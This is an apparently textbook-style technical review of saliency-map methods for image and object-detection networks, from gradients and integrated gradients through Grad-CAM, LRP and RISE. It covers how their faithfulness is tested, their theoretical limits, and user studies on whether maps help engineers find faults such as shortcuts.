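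The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the change in score per unit of change in that pixel. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the gradient is the pixel's weight. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. A third approach is to remove the pixel and measure how far the score falls. Every pixel in an image must have a value, so removing one means replacing its value with another, called the baseline.

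| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Fall in score, black baseline | Grey baseline (0.5) | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pixel A has the largest gradient, so brightening it would raise the score faster than brightening any other pixel, but at its present value it contributes nothing compared with black. Gradient times input matches removal with a black baseline here because the score is linear, but the two can differ in a deep network. Pixel C lowers the score compared with black and raises it compared with white.

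The choice of baseline affects whether a saliency map can highlight a pedestrian's black coat. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if black is encoded as 0, gradient times input can never highlight a black ball on a white background. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) nevertheless recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, since it contains no object and the network's score for it is usually near zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) object that black pixels are themselves features. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the image or an average over many training images, but every baseline depends on an assumption about what counts as "absent".

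### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

In a deep network, the software obtains the gradients for all pixels together. A forward pass computes the score S from the image x. A backward pass then starts at S and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The resulting map is

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

often displayed as absolute values. These maps tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient of a single pixel can change sharply between two images that people cannot tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the n maps:

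M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well in their examples, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. The map therefore describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of the smoothed score either.

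### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues use the score S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the real image x:

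IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score.

The values for all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps and can check whether it used enough by comparing the sum of the values with this difference. For the four-pixel score, integrated gradients reproduce the last three columns of the table. The values add up to 0.6 with a black baseline and to −5.4 with a white one, because an all-white image would score 6.

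Completeness determines the total but not how the method divides it among the pixels. A curved path between the same two images gives the same total but can divide it differently. The straight path also passes through artificially dimmed images, on which the network may behave erratically because it never trained on anything like them.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with features inside the network instead of pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, computes feature maps, grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM uses the maps A¹, A² and so on from the last convolutional layer.

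1. A forward pass computes the feature maps and the score S.
2. A partial backward pass computes the gradient of S with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. The software averages these gradients over all cells of feature map k to get its weight, α_k.
4. It adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

L = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with activations of 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A cell with activations of 0 and 2 gets −0.4, which becomes 0.

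The map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image. The distant figure from the first section, which is fifteen pixels tall, would fit into one cell. The averaging in step 3 also discards information about where in the image each feature map mattered. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying activations and gradients cell by cell.

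Stocco and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for their steering network because, they say, Grad-CAM does not work for networks that output a number. Selvaraju and colleagues say that Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output. The difficulty may instead be step 4, which sets negative values to zero. If positive angles mean steering right, this step keeps only the regions that contributed to steering right.

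In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to the class score of one box from the object detector YOLOv3. The map highlighted all objects of similar classes in the image, so it could not show why the detector had output that box.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to distribute. It assigns the whole score to the output unit and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each input of a unit a share proportional to its contribution. If unit j has relevance R_j and input i contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij to it, then

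R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j] × R_j

where i′ runs over all inputs of unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 has two inputs that contribute 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. If the contributions are 1 and −0.9, they almost cancel, and the inputs receive 60 and −54. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to limit such extremes, though some relevance then disappears. For the four-pixel score, the basic rule gives the same values as gradient times input.

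LRP's result can depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function. For non-negative inputs a and b, they are

max(0, a − 1 − b) and max(0, max(0, a − 1) − b)

At a = 3 and b = 1, both networks output 1. The rule above gives a and b relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network, but 2 and −1 in the other. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list LRP as independent of the implementation under its standard rules. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

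### VisualBackProp

Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA wanted maps fast enough to display in a moving car. Their method, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) describe in *VisualBackProp*, needs no gradients:

1. In each convolutional layer, the software averages all feature maps into one.
2. It enlarges the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the one before it and multiplies the two, cell by cell.
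3. It repeats this with each earlier layer until the map has the size of the image.

A region stays bright only if it produced strong activity in every layer. The map combines relevance from the deep layers with detail from the early ones. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, ran the method on a test car's computer alongside PilotNet, a network that steers from camera images. The maps highlighted lane markings, the edges of parked cars and grass at the roadside.

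A saliency map normally refers to one output, but a VisualBackProp map does not. The method doesn't use PilotNet's last three layers, which turn features into a steering command, so retraining only those layers to steer the opposite way would leave the map unchanged. VisualBackProp also averages activity without weights, so it cannot distinguish between features that raise the output, features that lower it, and features that the last layers ignore.

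### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The software covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, then moves the patch and repeats. In one comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64 by 64 pixel window in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 441 forward passes on a 224 by 224 image. Covering one patch at a time may also miss redundant evidence. If either a pedestrian's head or her legs are enough for a high score, hiding only one of them barely changes the score.

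RISE hides many regions at once:

1. The software draws a 7-by-7 grid in which each cell is visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount to get a mask M.
3. It multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and records the network's score.
4. It repeats this N times and gives each pixel the average score of the masks that left it visible:

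value(pixel) = [S₁M₁(pixel) + … + S_N M_N(pixel)] / (N × 0.5)

For the four-pixel score, hiding each pixel independently would give average values of 0.3, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.8. The pixels rank in the same order as they do for removal with a black baseline, but pixel A gets 0.3 even though hiding it has no effect, so only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful.

D-RISE adapts the method to object detectors. For each masked image, it compares every new box the detector predicts with the box being explained. The similarity score is the product of the two boxes' overlap, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities and the new box's objectness score. A new box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.36. The highest similarity score becomes the weight of the mask.

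The resulting maps often extend beyond the box. For instance, Petsiuk and colleagues found that the tap above a sink helped a detector find the sink. Some detectors don't supply all three factors. YOLOv8's standard output lacks the full list of class probabilities, so *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) drops the class similarity, and its maps for that detector explain only the box's position and objectness.

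### Attention in transformers

Many newer vision networks, such as the detector DETR, are transformers. A transformer divides the image into patches, and each layer updates the features of every patch by mixing in features from the others. Attention weights set the proportions of this mixture. They are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made saliency map.

But a patch with a large attention weight can have little influence on the score. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.9 and features that would raise the score by 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and features that would raise it by 5. Their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5. Attention weights also have no sign, and in a classifier they are the same whether the class being explained is "cat" or "dog". Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, although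 other researchers regard attention as one plausible explanation among several.

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers by multiplying the matrices (A_l + I)/2, where A_l is the matrix of weights in layer l and the identity matrix I represents the information each patch keeps from itself. The product shows how information could have spread between patches, but it is still not specific to any particular output.

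Gradient-based methods fix this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen score with respect to that weight. They discard negative products and combine the rest across layers. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −0.2 drops out, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 3 counts as 0.3. A related approach extends LRP to transformers by distributing the score through the attention layers and the layers between them.

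### Passes, resolution and delay

| Method | Passes per map | Finest detail | Access needed | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Gradients | Feasible |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Pixel | Gradients | Difficult |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 of each | Pixel | Gradients | Difficult |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Cell of the last feature map | Feature maps, gradients | Feasible |
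| LRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Pixel | All layers | Feasible, with rules for each type of layer |
| VisualBackProp | 1 forward, plus less work than another | Nearly a pixel | Feature maps | Shown in a test car |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | Image patch | Attention weights | Depends on the software |
| Occlusion | Hundreds forward | Size of the window | Input and output | Impractical |
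| RISE | 4,000–8,000 forward | Cell of the mask, blurred | Input and output | Impractical |
| D-RISE | 5,000 forward | Cell of the mask, blurred | Input and output | Impractical |

On a laptop graphics chip, VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per map and LRP took 24.6. On a data-centre chip, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN. That time covers every box in the image, because all boxes can share the same masked images. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each box, so its running time grows with the number of road users.

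Counting passes gives only a rough estimate of the delay. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) timed many methods on one large transformer that recognises AI-generated photographs. Three Grad-CAM variants took 0.14 to 0.18 seconds, integrated gradients 1.0, rollout 2.2, SmoothGrad 9.2, RISE 15 and occlusion 45. Rollout was slower than integrated gradients, although it needs no backward pass. A camera that supplies 20 frames a second leaves 0.05 seconds per frame, so even the Grad-CAM variants would have been too slow to process every frame on that setup.

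Software faults can also make a saliency map misleading. One method that combines attention with gradients returned a blank map for every image because the code that computed the attention did not make its gradients available. A monitor that treated a blank map as a sign of low influence would have misclassified this fault.

### What no map shows

A saliency map does not show whether the output is correct. In another example from the RISE paper, a classifier reports a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" is bright on a black sheep. A person who recognises the sheep can tell that it caused the error. But the map for a correct "cow" output could look the same, with one animal highlighted.

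A saliency map also doesn't show how features combine. Suppose a detector needs both a head and legs to report a person, and its score is the smaller of two values, 1 for the head and 3 for the legs. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1 to the head and 0 to the legs. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion assigns 1 to each, for a total of twice the score. Neither result shows that the detector requires both. Some methods assign values to pairs of pixels instead, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs.

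The last gap concerns missed objects. When a detector misses the pedestrian behind the van, the maps for the other two people may well be dark where she stands, which means only that she did not influence their boxes. D-RISE can produce a map for her if someone draws the missing box by hand. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. The detector had therefore responded to part of the backpack and probably lost it at a later step. A map with no bright region would have suggested that the detector had never learned the relevant features.

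Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods cannot produce a saliency map for a missed object, because there is no output from which to start the backward pass. That may be too strict, since Miller and colleagues found that most missed objects had a well-placed candidate box that the detector later discarded, and an engineer could start from that candidate's score. Either way, the engineer needs to know where the missed object is, and this is unknown while the car is driving.

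## Does a saliency map show what the network used?

Suppose a detector outputs "person, 0.95" for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and the saliency map for that score highlights her head and legs. Painting over the pedestrian in the image lowers the score only to 0.90, while painting over the stripes instead lowers it to 0.30. The map is plausible because it matches what people expect, but it is not faithful, because the network relied mainly on the crossing. A map that highlighted the stripes would have been more faithful, even though it would have looked wrong.

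*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, requires a saliency map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Nobody has a list of those regions to check a map against, so researchers test maps indirectly. They randomise the network's weights, delete parts of the image, plant a cue in the training data, or compare the map with the object's bounding box.

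### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. At each stage they computed new maps for the same images and compared them with the originals. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

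Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop after randomising only the last layer. The outline survives because the method multiplies each average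 gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture itself remains visible in the map.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Gradients and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could have mistaken the network for a working one.

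In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much these tests prove, arguing that the choice of images can cause a method to fail them. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so any method's map may well mark it both before and after training. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. In their examples, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked both photographs for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

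Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, pure noise scores very well on the test because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. This favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should stay dark there. In a ResNet-34, a network whose layers have bypass connections, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after one layer's weights were randomised, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

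The ranking of methods also depended on the test. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test, but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The objections suggest that an engineer should also look more closely at a failure before discarding a method. For newer networks, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that randomisation changes the maps moderately to strongly across saliency methods, and generally strongly for pretrained vision transformers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to pretrained detectors, and an engineer has to check each combination of detector and saliency method.

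### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test, which the RISE paper popularised, removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest in the map, and records the network's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall steeply. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should make the score rise steeply.

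Both tests create images unlike any the network was trained on. A pedestrian-shaped grey hole may lower the score because the network used the pedestrian, or because it was never trained on images with grey holes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour.

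| Network and images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, intact images | 76.7% |
| Original network, 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| New networks trained on such images | 63.5% |

Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still present, and the original network failed mainly because the images looked strange.

Remove and retrain (ROAR) tests a saliency method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, then training new networks on the result. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels were informative. A check on artificial data, in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, used the worst possible ranking, which places the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

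Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at finding informative pixels in photographs. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but a version that squares each map before averaging did far better than random.

But ROAR tests a new network instead of the one in the car. Suppose the original detector recognises people by their heads. If the test deletes every head from the images, a new network can learn to use legs instead. Its accuracy then barely falls, so a map that correctly highlighted the heads gets a poor score.

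Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the test deletes it, and the new network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map again gets a poor score. Their alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise, to make the hole's shape hard to recognise. ROAD needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation, and its rankings depend less on whether the test deletes the most or the least important pixels first.

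*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points out that results still vary with the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a good insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce a high output. The network may reach that output using different internal features than it used on the whole image.

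### Planting a known cue

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding in advance what the network will use. For example, an engineer could add a small yellow square to some training images and label all of them "van", whatever they show. If the network learns this rule, adding the square to a photograph of a dog will change the output to "van". The engineer then knows the cause of the error and can check whether the map for "van" marks the square.

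*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) builds a benchmark on this idea and offers a better way to delete pixels. Because the original photograph exists without the planted pattern, the test can restore the original pixels wherever the map is bright. These pixels contain no extra information about the planted class, so the shape of the restored area reveals little or nothing about the answer.

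A planted square is small, sharp and decisive, while natural cues are often none of these. A saliency method that highlights the square may still miss a cue spread across the whole frame, such as a slight colour cast, or one that affects the output only in combination with another. The test is therefore more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones.

### Overlap with object boxes

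Driving datasets already contain boxes around objects, so it is easy to measure how well a map overlaps with them. One such measure, the pointing game, counts how often the brightest point of the map lies inside the box. But the box shows where the object is, not what the network used. According to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), such a measure penalises a faithful map if the classifier relies on the surroundings. In the opening example, the misleading map of the pedestrian would score higher.

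A saliency map can also get a high overlap score without depending on the network. Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, so a map that highlights the centre of every image may score well.

### Heatmaps for an AI-image detector

In July 2026, Kuturin and colleagues ran both deletion and overlap tests on the same saliency maps. Their transformer-based networks classify product photographs as real or AI-generated. Some test photographs were real except for one region that an AI tool had changed, and a mask recorded the region the tool was instructed to edit. A saliency method passed the deletion test if deleting the regions it marked lowered the network's raw score reliably more than deleting random regions did.

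No method passed on 100 edited photographs with an early version of the network. One method returned a blank map for all 100 because of the software fault described in the previous section. RISE returned maps, but only four contained any positive values. The other 96 maps were for the same 96 photographs that the network had classified as real. If every masked copy of a photograph gets a negative score, every pixel in its RISE map is negative too. The test therefore mostly measured maps of a nearly constant output.

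Kuturin and colleagues then repeated the test on 200 edited photographs with a better network. This time, 12 of the 15 saliency methods passed, and the three that failed were all variants of Grad-CAM. The table shows some of the results, along with three control maps made without using the network. Overlap is the average precision with which the map's bright pixels fall inside the edited region.

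| Map | Extra fall in score compared with random deletion | Overlap with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | – | 0.17 |
| Blob at the centre (control) | 0.04, not reliable | 0.46 |
| Edges in the image (control) | 0.02, not reliable | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 0.01, not reliable | 0.11 |

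The blob at the centre had nearly the best overlap of all the maps tested but failed the deletion test, while occlusion had far less overlap and one of the best deletion results.

The deletion test may have favoured occlusion, because the test blurred the deleted regions and occlusion also works by blurring. With the early network, replacing regions with the average colour instead of a blur changed one method's result from −0.8 to +2.4, although neither figure was reliably different from zero. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with the better network. They state that none of their results demonstrates a faithful explanation.

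Their project also contained an accidental cue. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. The first network they trained reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9999. When they saved the generated images as WebP too, the area fell to 0.73, so much of the apparent skill came from recognizing the file format. They found this by changing the format, not by looking at a saliency map. Traces of compression run through the whole image, so even a faithful map would not have highlighted a compact region.

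### An impossibility result

The tests so far don't rule out a better saliency method that solves the problem. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one large family of methods has a limit that no refinement within the family can remove.

Suppose a score depends on the brightness x of a single region, which is currently 0.8, and the baseline is black, x = 0. Consider two possible networks:

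f(x) = 0.75x² − x and g(x) = −0.4x

| Brightness | 0 (baseline) | 0.8 (actual) | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| g | 0 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

When there is only one region, a complete method such as integrated gradients assigns it the whole difference from the baseline score, which is −0.32 for both networks. Brightening the region lowers the score of g, as the negative value seems to imply, but brightening it to 1 raises the score of f. The map is the same for both networks, so a user cannot tell from it which one is in the car.

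A value of zero can be misleading in the same way. If the score is h(x) = x² − 0.8x, where x is the region's brightness, the region gets a value of 0 at x = 0.8, but brightening it to 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.2.

The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs, under these conditions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, meet both conditions.
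- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible networks include ones that behave in either of two ways near the actual image and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

A user may want to decide from the map whether a small change in a feature would affect the score. Any rule for doing so has a worst-case recall no higher than its worst-case false alarm rate, so in the worst case it is no better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score.

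This result describes the worst case over all networks that meet the conditions, and training might produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. On three image datasets, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the maps predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, but so were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover. Integrated gradients also did poorly when Kuturin and colleagues changed a fifth of the image at a time. Its error in predicting the effects was 3.3, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the control maps. The larger changes are a useful check because single pixels rarely matter much to a classifier, so maps that fail on them might still have worked for whole regions.

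Several options remain despite the theorem. Complete and linear methods work if the network is linear. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, and in the example it is +0.2 for f and −0.4 for g. A user can also skip the map, change the feature and run the network again. If a tenth of the possible changes would clearly alter the score, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of finding one. For ten pixels together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change matters, without false alarms. This assumes that the score never changes faster than the input. At 59 milliseconds per run, the time for one pass in the segmentation study by Landgraf and colleagues, 20,000 runs would take about 20 minutes, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow for a moving car.

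When features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, equally accurate networks can rely on different ones. A later theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each network, stay the same across all the networks and put every pair in order. The paper includes a computer-checked proof.

### Uses that survive, and checks to run first

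Saliency maps remain useful for suggesting what to test. If the map for "person" is bright on a crossing, an engineer might suspect that the network relies on the crossing and test this with photographs of people elsewhere. The evidence does not support using a map alone to conclude that the network ignored a dark region, to predict the effect of changing the scene, or to certify that a detector uses the right parts of the image.

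Maps can also be unstable. When Kuturin and colleagues added slight random noise to their images, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about zero for integrated gradients and two Grad-CAM variants. One can also alter a saliency map without changing the prediction.

An engineer who wants to rely on a map could start with these checks, roughly in order of effort:

1. Count the blank maps, and confirm that the output varies between images. A map of a nearly constant score has little to explain.
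2. Add slight noise to the image and compute the map again. If the bright regions move while the score stays the same, the map is too unstable to interpret.
3. Randomise the network's weights. If the map barely changes, find out why before using it.
4. Delete the marked regions with at least two kinds of replacement, such as blur and average colour, and compare the fall in score with that for a random map, a blob at the centre and an edge map.
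5. Change the suspected cue itself in many images, for example by erasing the crossing while leaving the pedestrian in place, and measure how the detector's score changes.

Only the last check directly tests whether the detector depends on the crossing, and an engineer who already suspects the crossing can run it without a saliency map.

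## Do saliency maps help people find faults or supervise a system?

A saliency map that helps an engineer inspect a network can be useless to a driver supervising a system in operation. The engineer can choose which images to study and edit them to test a suspicion. A supervisor has to accept or reject each output as it comes, and a driver may have only a second or two to do so. The evidence that saliency maps help is stronger for engineers than for supervisors.

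### NVIDIA's inspection of PilotNet

The saliency maps of PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, looked reassuring. They even highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the engineers believed that no such vehicle had appeared in the training data. They left out a crosswalk line that ran across the road. Bojarski and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted regions really controlled the steering:

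1. They selected all pixels above a brightness threshold in the map and widened these regions by 30 pixels.
2. They shifted only these regions sideways, left the rest of the image in place and ran PilotNet on the result.
3. They repeated this with only the background shifted, and again with the whole image shifted.
4. For each size of shift, they took the median change in the steering output over 200 images.

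Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This is better evidence than a plausible map because the engineers changed the image and measured the result. But they moved all the highlighted regions together, so the test does not show whether PilotNet relied on lane markings or on parked cars. They also did not compare the map with a simple edge detector, which might have selected many of the same regions. And a median over 200 images can hide the few in which PilotNet steers by something irrelevant, which an engineer looking for faults most needs to find.

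### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Several groups looked for shortcuts in networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022) presents saliency maps for two such networks. The maps for a transformer highlighted the lungs, including patterns that doctors use for diagnosis. The maps for an older convolutional network highlighted shoulders and arms and sometimes missed the lungs entirely. Shoulders contain no direct evidence of a lung infection, so an engineer who saw these maps would have good reason to suspect a shortcut.

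Saliency maps do not prove that a system has a fault, since a map may misrepresent what the system relied on. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes an earlier investigation that combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of an image. That investigation found that many COVID-19 systems with high scores relied on shortcuts.

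An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how easily an engineer could misread a saliency map. The exercise adds a white 5-by-5-pixel marker to the top-left corner of every car in the training images, but not to any cat. The trained network classifies 98.0% of marked test images correctly but only 63.0% of clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always lies on the marker.

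In 92% of clean images, the map's brightest point still falls in that corner, although nothing is there. The network may have learned that an empty corner means "cat". An engineer who had only clean images might dismiss the bright corner as noise. The textbook concludes that maps can expose the shortcut, but only if the user knows to check for it.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a detector sometimes labels delivery vans as buses. An engineer could investigate as follows, with invented numbers.

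1. **Choose the failures.** Before looking at any map, the engineer draws 40 images at random from all those in which a van was labelled "bus".
2. **Match them with successes.** For each failure, the engineer finds a correctly labelled van at a similar distance, in similar light and from the same camera.
3. **Compare the maps.** The engineer computes a map of the "bus" score for all 80 vans. A colleague who does not know which images are failures notes what each map highlights. The painted words "BUS LANE" are bright in 28 failures and 9 successes.
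4. **Form a hypothesis.** The painted words raise the "bus" score.
5. **Change the cue.** The engineer erases the words from the failures and paints them into successes that lack them. As a control, the engineer also erases an equally large piece of some other road marking.
6. **Measure the output.** Erasing the words lowers the average "bus" score from 0.72 to 0.35, while the control edit lowers it only to 0.70. Adding the words to the successes raises the score from 0.10 to 0.41.
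7. **Count what remains.** Erasing the words corrects the label in 22 of the 40 failures. The other 18 need another explanation, so the engineer returns to step 3.

It is essential to include images the system got right, because a map may highlight painted words in every image, whether or not they cause errors. The maps also have to be computed for the "bus" score, since that is the output that went wrong.

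Random selection and the final count guard against ending the search too early. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews interviews in which some AI developers stopped searching once a few examples had revealed an apparent fault, which left it unclear whether the fault affected the whole dataset.

Software can automate part of this work. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that lists possible biases of a classifier, tests them on images and revises the list according to the classifier's scores. In one example, a dog classifier gives higher scores to white dogs. The agent relies on experiments, as in steps 4 to 6, so an audit could start from its list of hypotheses instead of a saliency map.

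### Can people tell a faulty network from a sound one?

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, of which 47 compared people with and without maps. Of these 47, 55% reported benefits, 30% negative effects and 70% null results. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, and they do not reflect the size of the effects. Benefits were most consistent in tasks where people looked for bugs or biases. Most of the 68 studies tested laypeople, and only about 6% tested AI experts.

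*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the clearest positive results, from online experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied images together with a network's answers, and some also saw saliency maps. All of them then predicted the network's answers for new images, without maps. In one task, the network was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it classified similar leaves. The third used everyday photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

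The table shows the share of correct predictions in the last of three sessions. Guessing would give about 50%.

| What participants saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM improved people's predictions by 21 percentage points when the network relied on the background, which is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. For the misclassified photographs, no method gave a clear benefit. A map can show that the network used a fox's face, but not why it chose the wrong species of fox. Scores from tests of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people.

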